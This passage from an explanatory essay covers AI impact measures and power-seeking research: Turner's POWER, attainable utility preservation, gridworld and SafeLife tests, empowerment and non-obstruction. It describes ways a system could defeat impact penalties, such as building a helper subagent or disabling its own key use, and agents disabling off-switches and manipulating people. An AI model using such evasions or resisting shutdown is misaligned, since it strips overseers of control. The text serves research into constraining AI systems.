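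A third possibility is to treat motivation as part of the state, like the time or how much of the form is left. Suppose that each hour she is either willing or unwilling to go on, and that she gets nothing done at the desk when she is unwilling. At home she is willing with probability 0.56 each hour. Even the best policy in this model finishes at home only one time in ten, so V∗ itself falls to 70 and the library is the best choice. The modeller no longer has to decide once and for all whether "work for an hour" is on her list of actions, because the action can succeed when she is willing and fail when she is not.

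Treating motivation this way also makes it something she can manage. If her friend's hourly calls worked as well as the library does, they would raise the best-achievable value from 70 to 80. In the original model they add nothing, because a perfect planner would have finished without them. The disadvantage is that the model treats her as unable to work whenever she is unwilling. At eight o'clock the only obstacle may be that she would rather watch television, and treating this preference like a power cut settles most of the dispute about what she could do by assumption.

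The table compares the definitions. In the row for errors, she errs in one hour in ten in both places. The last column gives her value at six if she is about to stay in by mistake, with the library open and no fuller return available.

| Definition | Library closes | Fuller return withdrawn | About to stay in by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable | 100 → 100 | 160 → 100 | 100 |
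| Predicted | 70 → 10 | 70 → 70 | 10 |
| Best place, with fixed habits | 70 → 10 | 70 → 70 | 70 |
| Best policy, with errors | 66 → 66 | 85 → 66 | 66 |
| Motivation as part of the state | 70 → 10 | 70 → 70 | 70 |

Treating habits as fixed and including motivation in the state both give sensible results for the two events. Both are also more useful than predicted value to anyone advising the woman, because they show what she would lose by making the wrong choice at six. But they give sensible results only because the modeller already knew which of her habits she could overcome by deciding to.

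### Power as an average over goals

So far the woman's only goal has been to file her return. Turner distinguishes events that matter to people with particular goals from events that matter to almost anyone. Hearing that Bob likes her is good news for Mary because of what she happens to want, whereas a raise would help her with nearly any goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it, they give every state in a Markov decision process a random reward between 0 and 1, drawing each one independently from the same distribution. Each complete set of rewards stands for a possible goal. They then average the optimal value over all these goals, and rescale the result:

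*POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (average V∗(s) − average reward of a single state)*

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1, however much weight the agent gives to the future.

Suppose all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and an agent can step into either of two rooms and stay there. Its power is 2/3, because the higher of the two rooms' rewards averages 2/3. With three rooms, its power would be 3/4. An agent with only one possible future has the lowest possible power, 1/2, which is the average reward.

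Delay reduces power. If the agent has to spend one step in a corridor before it can choose among three rooms, its power is ½ × (1 − γ) + ¾ × γ. With γ at 0.9 this is 0.725, which is more than it would have with two rooms and no corridor. With γ at 0.5 it is 0.625, which is less. The two layouts give equal power when γ is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues use this measure to argue that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. They prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, actions that lead to more power are more likely to be optimal for a randomly drawn goal. This isn't true everywhere. In one of their counterexamples, the best path for an agent that cares very little about the future leads through the less powerful of two states with a probability of about 0.91.

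Because POWER is built from V∗, it mostly describes the environment. Turner has also proved that, in a finite deterministic environment, the optimal values for all possible goals are enough to reconstruct how the states connect. The values of a single fixed policy would contain information only about the paths that policy takes. Someone who knew only how the woman's evenings go would learn nothing about the fuller return, because she never completes it.

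This is also the measure's main weakness as an account of what a real agent can do. It assumes that the agent would find and follow the best policy for each goal, and few agents come close. The model also lets the agent see the full state, so, as in ATL, the robber would count as able to open the safe. Turner later wrote that it was wrong to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, as many of his posts on power had done. In his later view, reward shapes a system's behaviour during training, which gives less reason to expect the trained system to follow the policy that maximises reward.

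An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption of optimality. A natural way to do this is to replace the maximum value with the value of the policy the agent would follow if it had the goal in question. For example, an agent might ignore one of the three rooms, whatever its goal, but always choose the better of the other two. Its power is then 2/3 instead of 3/4. If someone locks the ignored room, power in the optimal sense falls from 3/4 to 2/3, but power in the relaxed sense stays at 2/3. An agent that picks a room at random has a relaxed power of 1/2, however many rooms there are.

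But it isn't always clear what an agent would do "if it had the goal". In a later discussion, a reader asked Turner whether "able" referred to what an agent might achieve in the universes we could actually be living in, or to what it could achieve if it had that goal. Turner said he meant the second. This is close to the conditional analysis of ability and has a similar difficulty. The woman stops working because she would rather watch television. If giving her the goal of finishing also removes her liking for television, she finishes and scores 100 for that goal on the relaxed measure. If the liking is a habit she keeps whatever her goals are, she scores 10 at home.

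Turner's later work on why agents seek power covers decision-makers that are not optimal. They include satisficers, which accept any result that is good enough, and, more broadly, systems whose choices someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. The results describe which actions such systems tend to choose, but they don't determine how much power to credit to an agent that never looks in the third room. Designers have to decide this when they penalise a system for changes in what it can attain, or try to measure how much power the people around it have.

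## Impact penalties and the system's own predictions

Turner thinks people react to changes in their predicted value, but the penalty he designed for AI systems measures changes in best-achievable value. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), reduces a system's reward when an action changes how well the system could achieve various goals that nobody has asked it to pursue. Using predicted values in the same formula would produce a very different penalty.

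### How the penalty works

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers designers who give a system the wrong reward and correct it once they see the mistake. The correction comes too late if the system has already done something irreversible. The designers can't protect the correct goal itself, because they don't yet know what it is. But a single action often affects many goals. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. A system that avoids interfering with a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably avoid interfering with the correct one too.

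For an action *a* in a state *s*, AUP works as follows:

1. The designers specify a reward R(s, a) for the task, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. They add a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The list can be random, and the correct goal doesn't have to be on it.
3. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the system estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the best-achievable value for that goal once it has taken the action.
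4. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing for one step, written ∅.
5. It adds up the differences between the two estimates, counting gains and losses alike.

*PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals*

This sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying them all by ten would multiply the penalty by ten, although the system's abilities would be the same. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive, the designers can correct for this by dividing by the total value of doing nothing:

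*SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

*R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)*

The designers choose λ, which is at least 0. A higher λ makes the system more cautious. The system then looks for the policy that collects the most R_AUP.

The system never pursues an auxiliary goal. Qᵢ describes what would happen if it dropped its task after the present action and pursued goal *i* perfectly.

### The master key

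A robot is assigned to empty the bins in an office corridor, and the caretaker offers it the master key. One of its auxiliary goals is to enter a locked room. Without the key, the best it could do for that goal is wait by the door in case someone opens it, which is worth 2. With the key, it could go straight in, which is worth 10. Taking the key therefore changes the best value it could achieve for that goal by 8, which is the penalty before scaling.

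There are no bins in the locked room, so the robot predicts that it will never go in, with or without the key. Its predicted value for the auxiliary goal is 0 either way. If the designers used predicted values in the formula, the penalty would be 0.

How much a penalty of 8 matters depends on the other auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two more:

| Auxiliary goal | Value of doing nothing | Value of taking the key | Difference |
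| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the locked room | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Stay near the window | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Keep the battery charged | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | | 9 |

With λ at 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 9/50, or about 0.12. If emptying the bins is worth 1 and the key would help, the robot might well take the key. If "enter the locked room" were the only auxiliary goal, it would lose 0.67 × 8/2, or about 2.7, and would leave the key alone.

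The example also depends on the caretaker taking the key home if the robot does nothing. Suppose she instead leaves it on a hook beside the robot. If the robot did nothing for one step and then pursued the locked room, it would take the key one step later. With a discount factor of 0.996, doing nothing is worth 9.96, and the penalty for taking the key falls to 0.04. In AUP's sense of "could", a robot next to the hook can already enter the room, so taking the key adds almost nothing to what it can do. For the same reason, a robot that has already taken the key incurs almost no penalty for using it.

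### Which value to use

The case for best-achievable value is that it measures power before anyone uses it. The robot's prediction that it will never enter the room may be wrong. Its owners might give it a new task, or someone might steal it along with the key. Turner also has a more general reason to penalise capacity, which he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. He conjectures that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because a system that pursues one well has a reason to take power from people. If he is right, the designers should worry about a system that collects keys, whatever it predicts it will do with them.

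Predicted values would also make the penalty circular. To calculate the penalty, the system would have to predict its own actions, which depend partly on the penalty.

Suppose the robot already has the key and is standing at the locked door. Cutting through the room would save time, worth 1 in task reward. Entering is worth 10 on the auxiliary goal, and the designers subtract half of any change in predicted value, without scaling. If the robot predicts that it would enter on the next step after waiting, its predicted value is almost the same whether it waits or enters now, so the penalty for entering is about 0 and it enters. If it predicts that it would stay out, entering raises its predicted value from 0 to 10. The penalty is then 5, which is more than the shortcut is worth, so it stays out. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, and the formula doesn't determine which one the robot will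 make.

The designers could avoid this by making the predictions from a fixed policy, such as the one the robot followed before they added the penalty. That would give the penalty a definite value, but the predictions might stop being true once the penalty changed the robot's behaviour. The penalty would still not apply to abilities that the old policy never used. Best-achievable value isn't circular in this way, because the best way to pursue an auxiliary goal doesn't depend on what the robot will do.

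The argument for basing the penalty on predicted value is that a penalty based on best-achievable value also penalises harmless capacity. A robot that learns the floor plan of a whole building would be penalised because it could then achieve many more goals, even if it only uses the plan to find the bins. Turner accepts that AUP similarly penalises a system for connecting to the internet, even where nobody would call that a big deal, because the formula measures the effect on the system's own abilities.

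One reader of Turner's first post on the method thought this would be a serious problem in practice. The reader expected that a penalty strong enough to stop catastrophic plans would also stop most useful ones, and that weakening it enough to allow the useful plans would allow the catastrophic ones too. Turner's answer is to start with a very high λ and lower it slowly until the system does something reasonably helpful. This is safe if the gap between the two kinds of plan is wide enough, for example if a catastrophe requires ten times as much power as the most far-reaching plan the designers would want. The disagreement is largely about whether such a gap exists, and designers can't check this by trying the catastrophic plans.

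Best-achievable value seems the better choice for a penalty meant to detect power early. If that penalty blocks something harmless, the designers can see that the robot isn't doing its job and adjust λ, but a predicted value of 0 gives them no warning that the robot has the key.

### Five small grids

In *Conservative Agency*, the researchers tested AUP on five gridworlds, simple computer games in which an agent moves between squares. The agent had at most 20 steps and usually got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. In each level it could also cause one side effect, which cost it 2 points on a hidden score:

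- Crate: the agent can push a crate into a corner from which nobody can get it out.
- Human: the agent can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Off-switch: the level ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch.
- Vase: the agent gets its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and can then put the vase back on the belt.
- Pallet: the agent can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

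The researchers gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals, with λ at 0.67 and a discount factor of 0.996. It learned their values over 6,000 plays of each level. In the full version of AUP, the agent also had a perfect model of the level and looked nine steps ahead. The table shows whether each version got the best possible outcome.

| Version | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
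| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| No looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting state as baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Never having acted as baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Penalty for losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The choice of baseline explains the failures with the vase and the pallet. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, so it stops the pallet. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, where the vase is broken, a rescued vase adds to the penalty at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Full AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.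 The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue.

Gains are penalised as well as losses because of the off-switch. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is switched off, so penalising only losses doesn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Looking ahead matters for the same reason the hook does in the key example. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. An agent that looks ahead compares being active some steps later with being shut down, so the penalty is far larger.

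Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. If the best achievable values of different goals were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number of goals before one happened to protect the crate. The result is decent evidence that the values are related, at least in small grids. The table is weaker evidence that AUP would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose levels to illustrate particular design choices, and each level has only one obvious side effect.

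### Relative reachability

The last version in the table is a rival method, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state is as follows:

*reachability = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can give*

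Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to reach the state, and γ is a discount factor. A state the agent can reach in two steps scores γ², and one it can never reach scores 0. This is also a best-achievable measure because it is defined over "any policy", so a state's score does not depend on whether the agent will ever go to that state.

Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state. They expect relative reachability would pass all five levels if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The main practical difference is the amount of computation. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states, while AUP needs values for only a few goals.

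The methods can also differ in how heavily they penalise the same effect. If an agent paints part of a wall yellow and can't remove the paint, it can no longer reach any state with a clean wall, so relative reachability would give a large penalty. AUP would give a much smaller one, because few goals depend on the wall's colour. A reader pointed out that relative reachability could have much the same benefit if designers described states with only a few features. But they would then have to decide whether to include the wall's colour.

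### SafeLife

A gridworld of this kind has dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The paper also noted that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* studied this the following year. In SafeLife, the agent gets reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. It gets none for leaving the green cells alone, and it can easily wreck their patterns on the way. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

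The researchers let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. They did this because random goals like those in the gridworlds would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward each action could lead to, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The researchers compared this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning method, without the penalty.

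| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build grey cells (easy version) | higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, with more green cells around | lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells (easy version) | about the same | about 75% |

A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks. Hardly anything changes on its own in those tasks, so the agent usually caused any difference from the start. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually got no reward. AUP's advantage in that task is the most impressive result, since most real environments change on their own.

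Surprisingly, one meaningless goal was enough. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns lowers the highest achievable value of many goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect it. They were less able to explain their results with four and eight auxiliary goals, because in the gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. They also found that the agent stopped moving entirely when λ was too high.

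These experiments measured "could" only approximately. The formula requires the best achievable value, but the agent used a network's estimate of that value after a million steps of practice. If the network hadn't learned some way of raising the auxiliary reward, the penalty didn't include that ability. In the main comparison, the researchers also tested agents on the same levels used for training, and the penalty did nothing to prevent damage during training.

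### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, found that a clever system could get around AUP by building a helper, or subagent, to do what the penalty discourages the system from doing itself.

In his example, a robot gets its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. The corridor has teleporters along it, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere it likes from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers add one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. Suppose the red button is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot is two moves from a teleporter and needs one more move to teleport, its best-achievable value is 100 × 0.9³, or about 73. One move closer, it is 81, so the unscaled penalty for approaching is about 8. With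 a high enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

So far the penalty works. But now suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby.

| Step | The robot's best-achievable value for the red button | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot builds and programs the helper | still 73, because its quickest route is to walk to the teleporter itself | 0 |
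| It switches the helper on | still 73, if the helper waits a couple of turns before moving | 0 |
| The helper goes to a teleporter | may change | 0, because the robot is doing nothing |
| The helper teleports to the blue button | may change | 0, because the robot is doing nothing |

The robot would get a penalty at the second step if switching on the helper gave it a quicker way to the red button, for example because the helper would carry the robot there on request. The helper's short wait prevents this. After that, the robot does nothing for ever, and its penalty is always 0 because the formula with the stepwise baseline compares doing nothing with itself.

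Comparing the present with a world in which the robot never acted makes the trick harder but doesn't rule it out. The helper now has to keep the robot's best-achievable value at what it would have been in that world. It could promise to take the robot to the red button on request, in exactly the time the robot would have needed by itself, and then dismantle the robot's legs. The robot could still reach the button just as quickly, but only by asking, which it never does. In Armstrong's most extreme version, the robot sits in a box inside the helper, which has promised to obey orders that the robot will never give. He concluded that a helper could probably neutralise most of AUP's penalty even with this baseline. He thought relative reachability would hold up better, because it is meant to ensure that the agent keeps enough power, and the helper's promises do ensure that.

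The helper resembles the guardian angel in Koon's example, who interferes only if the man is about to choose the woodchipper. AUP measures what the robot would achieve if it pursued the red button, so a helper that acts only if the robot pursues the button can set the measured ability without affecting anything the robot will actually do.

A system can get around the penalty even without a helper. The robot in the office could first fit itself with a device that stops it from using a key on the one door its auxiliary goal mentions. It could then take the master key, which opens every other door in the building, and its best-achievable value for "enter the locked room" would still be 2. The designers wanted to limit what the robot could do, but they only ensured that it won't unlock one particular door. Armstrong made a similar point about his own example. With a helper in place, AUP in effect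 becomes either a rule against changing the result the auxiliary goal will actually get, which is close to a penalty on predicted value, or no rule at all.

The obvious remedy is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but the designers would then need to define what a helper is and what it could do. Armstrong pointed out that the robot might instead roll a boulder down the corridor onto the blue button. It makes little sense to ask how well the boulder could have reached the red button if it had wanted to, much as it made little sense to say that Mars could be elsewhere in its orbit. But a helper whose program only takes it straight ahead is hardly different from a boulder.

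### Turner's changes

Turner thought the loophole was a fault in the measure's design, not in the idea behind it. In 2020 he proposed several changes, the most important of which was to replace the auxiliary goals with the system's own task. He argued that because a system seeks power in order to do better at its task, it can't gain that power without becoming better at the task, though it might gain it without becoming better at some auxiliary goal.

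He also removed the immediate reward from the comparison, so that the system doesn't pay for simply doing its job. He stopped penalising losses, since a cautious system often has to pass up chances to do its task as well as possible. Finally, he changed the scaling. A very capable system might have a best-achievable value close to the maximum whatever happens, so even a large gain in power would make only a small difference to the number. The new penalty is:

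*λ × max(Vₐ − V∅, 0) / (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅))*

Vₐ is the expected best-achievable value for the task after the system has taken the action, and V∅ is that value after it has done nothing. The denominator is what the system loses by doing nothing for one step. If this loss is zero, the system does nothing. In the off-switch level, the earlier version without lookahead disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

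Under this version, the penalty for taking the master key is 0 if the key doesn't help with emptying bins, because the best-achievable value for that task stays the same. Turner could reply that such a robot has no reason to take the key while it keeps its present task, but that doesn't cover cases where the owners give it a new task or a thief steals it. The new penalty avoids penalizing harmless capacity by ignoring every ability that is useless for the task, including some that could be dangerous if someone else controlled the robot.

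Turner credits Ofer, another critic of the method, with first pointing out that a helper could still defeat the new version, and Armstrong explained how. Suppose the helper takes ten turns to build. The robot programs it to delay everything for one turn before starting the task if construction finishes on time, but to start immediately if the robot paused for a turn during construction. The task gets done equally soon either way, so continuing construction gives the robot no higher value than doing nothing for a turn, and there is no penalty. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, which incurs no penalty, as before.

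Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the system's incentive to do this. He noted that critics had declared AUP doomed several times before, over problems that turned out to be fixable. He granted that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, which was some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder to fix.

### Turner's confidence, and later work

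When he finished the series of posts, Turner published the probabilities he gave to its main claims:

| Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| If the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true, the concept behind AUP prevents catastrophe | 85% |
| Systems that powerful reinforcement learning trains on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
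| The conjecture is true | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, for systems below human level | 65% |
| For superhuman systems, it is better to penalise gains in a system's ability to achieve its own goal than gains in its ability to achieve others | 65% |
| There is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe | 25% |

He was much more confident in the concept that a system should achieve its goal without gaining power than in anyone's chances of writing it as a simple formula. That fits the history of the subagent problem, in which each new formula had its own loophole. The figures also predate his change of mind about whether reward functions specify a system's goals. That change matters most for the claim about reinforcement learning.

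*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts λ as failures occur. Overman and Bayati object that AUP requires the best-achievable value of every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the system will do harm. Their overseers can score whatever they like, so the formula no longer determines which sense of "could" applies. But an overseer who scores the master key still has to decide whether to count what the robot could do with it.

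Other researchers have changed how the penalty is weighed against the task. In Turner's original formula, a large enough task reward can outweigh any penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs ahead of the task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also puts its constraint on harm to others first, and lets the system pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

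Some theory also supports limiting what a system can do, whether or not AUP is the way to do it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect reward, unless the designers specify that reward in astronomical detail. With suitably limited capabilities, the same agent can do better than it would by ignoring the reward.

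The direct evidence for AUP still comes mainly from experiments in the gridworlds and SafeLife, none of which tested whether a system would build a helper. Applying the original formula to a present-day AI agent would also require estimating how well the agent could pursue goals it has never tried to pursue. Its ordinary behaviour reveals little about this, as with Harding and Sharadin's tests of capability.

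## Measuring effects on people who will not use all their options

AUP's penalty depends on what the AI system itself could achieve, so it reflects harm to people only indirectly. Other researchers have tried to measure people's abilities directly, and they have to decide how to treat options that a person has but probably won't use.

Suppose a town pays a heating grant of 500 units to any household that fills in a form. One household in five wants the grant, but half of those give up on the form, so one in ten receives the money. The town then puts an AI system in charge of the service. The system could abolish the grant or make the form longer. With the longer form, only one in ten of the households that want the grant would finish. Any household that kept trying would finish either version, so in the planner's sense the longer form leaves every household able to do exactly what it could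 do before.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005:

*empowerment(s) = the largest I(A; S′) that any way of choosing A can give, starting in state s*

A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state it leads to. I is their mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about one by observing the other. If the result of every sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, so a free choice between two results gives one bit of empowerment.

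When the woman with the tax return sits down at home at six, she can fill in none, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the form by the end of the evening, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A power cut at eight would leave her three possible results and reduce her empowerment to about 1.6 bits. Luck does not add to empowerment. When the dealer lays out the cards after Kenny says "left" or "right", Kenny may get a red card, but his choice carries no information about the colour.

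Like the planner's labels, the woman's habits make no difference. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* that the formula's distribution over actions serves only to calculate the maximum and never produces behaviour. Each household in the town also has one bit with either version of the form, and none if the system abolishes the grant.

### Assistance without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could help someone without knowing her goal. In their gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks. They compared an assistant that raises the person's empowerment with one that infers her goal from her movements. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

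| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistants sometimes put a block on the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and the trial ran out of time. The empowering assistant avoided this but was slower than an assistant with a short, correct list of goals.

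The researchers also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with help from an automatic copilot. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so they gave the copilot a bonus that was larger when ten random sequences of actions would lead to more widely spread positions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game, so a copilot rewarded mainly for keeping options open gains little by letting the player land.

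Research on empowerment has continued, and some of it concerns the machine's own empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate an agent's empowerment by the number of skills it can carry out from a given state. Agents that maximised empowerment learned to build a house in the game Crafter. AUP is meant to restrain systems such as an assistant that maximises its own empowerment in this way.

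### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment is a variant that replaces the maximum in the formula with the person's actual policy. It measures how much information her actions carry about the future when she chooses them as she really does. If the system knows only the town's averages, a household's effective empowerment is 0.47 bits with the present form, because one household in ten completes it, and 0.14 bits with the longer form.

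This measure detects the loss of access that ordinary empowerment misses. Oddly, though, effective empowerment would fall to zero if the town made the form so easy that every household completed it, because an action everyone is certain to take carries no information.

For a writing assistant, this property is useful. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reason that a programmer has little influence over the result while she types code that anyone could have predicted. An assistant should write that code for her and stop when she reaches a real decision. To train one, they:

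1. took a finished program and cut it at a random point;
2. had a language model estimate how likely each possible length of the remaining text was;
3. trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold.

The method needs no ratings from users. The researchers trained the assistant on solutions to 4,138 programming problems, but another language model wrote those solutions, so the habits it learned to predict were not strictly human. In a test on 554 new problems, again with a language model in the programmer's role, the success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation.

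They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, with a cap on the length of its suggestions.

| Measure | Empowering assistant | Comparison assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred for actual use | 78% | 22% |
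| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). A smaller majority, 61%, found the empowering assistant's suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be due to chance. The preference is encouraging for the method, but the comparison assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, and some participants may have liked shorter ones. Preference and acceptance are also indirect evidence of empowerment, since people can enjoy an assistant that doesn't make them better able to finish a program.

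### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a test that compares a person's prospects with an AI switched on and switched off. For each goal P in some set S, one imagines that she has that goal and asks how well she would do by its standard. The function pol(P) gives the policy she would follow if P were her goal. The AI is non-obstructive if:

*V_P(on, pol(P)) ≥ V_P(off, pol(P)), for every goal P in S*

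V_P is the expected value for goal P, given what the AI will do if it is on. The AI doesn't need to know the person's goal or even have goals of its own.

Suppose S contains two goals, getting the heating grant and keeping one's income private from the town. One AI uses households' bank records to enrol them all automatically. Another offers to fill in the form for anyone who asks. The table gives the chance of achieving each goal.

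| Goal | AI off | Automatic enrolment | Help on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get the grant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Keep income private | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Help on request passes the test, but automatic enrolment fails because a household that wants privacy does worse with the AI on. The benefit to households that want the grant can't make up for this.

The test's result depends on what pol describes. Turner calls pol(P) the person's best plan for P, but he also says it should reflect her cognitive abilities. If pol describes how households actually act, the longer form fails the test because it lowers the chance of getting the grant from 0.5 to 0.1. If pol is the best policy available, the longer form passes because a household that wants the grant is certain to get it with either form.

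One reader pointed out that if the test assumes people pursue their goals well, an AI can pass it by empowering anyone who acts well and leaving everyone else to arbitrarily bad consequences. Turner answered that he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from a correctable AI, not as a rule for an AI to optimise. This is a fair reply, but anyone who uses the idea to assess a real system still needs a pol that includes people's mistakes.

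The same reader worried that the test would forbid an AI from sacrificing a little of one goal for a large gain in another. Turner suggested a margin, such as requiring 98% of what she would have achieved with the AI off.

### Passing the test by changing the person

The value with the AI on depends on how the person then acts, and the AI can influence that. Suppose it sends households alarming messages until they finish the form. The chance that a household that wants the grant gets it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the AI passes unless S includes a goal such as being left in peace.

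Turner thinks the test excludes harmful manipulation, because manipulation makes a person do the same thing whatever she wants. If she would end up with blue shoes no matter which shoes she preferred, the AI has obstructed most of her possible preferences about shoes. This argument works if we judge the result by the goal she started with. An AI that talks households out of wanting the grant then fails the test, because a household that began by wanting the grant ends up without it. But if pol(P) describes someone who keeps goal P throughout, the AI passes, because any household that still wanted the grant could get it as easily as before.

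Judging by the original goal has a drawback too. An honest adviser might tell a household that accepting the grant would make it lose a larger tax credit. The household would then drop its application, and the adviser would count as obstructing its goal of getting the grant. To distinguish the adviser from the manipulator, the measure would have to include a broader goal, such as having more money, and give it more weight.

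Repeating the test creates another loophole. After some years of help on request, residents may have forgotten how to fill in the form and would do badly with the AI off, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The test could avoid this by comparing the present with a world in which the town never switched the AI on, but that world becomes harder to estimate every year.

Such effects on people's conduct may already be occurring. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that real conversations with AI assistants can disempower users, and warns that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term power. One response is to restrict the AI's influence on people. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and corrigibility, which requires an AI to follow an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.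 They define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and show that it preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. A designer would still have to determine which influences are inappropriate.

### Power with habits and mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should try to increase people's power, and they build human limitations into their measure of power. Like Turner, they consider many possible goals, each a set of states a person might want to reach, without guessing which goal she has.

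The AI models a person as acting from habit, including social norms, with probability ν. Otherwise she makes a noisy choice in which better actions are more likely, and a number β sets how reliably she picks the best one. In the model, she also expects the worst from the AI, within whatever limits it has publicly committed to. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption, which they don't claim is realistic, because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments that people can plan around, such as labelling its buttons.

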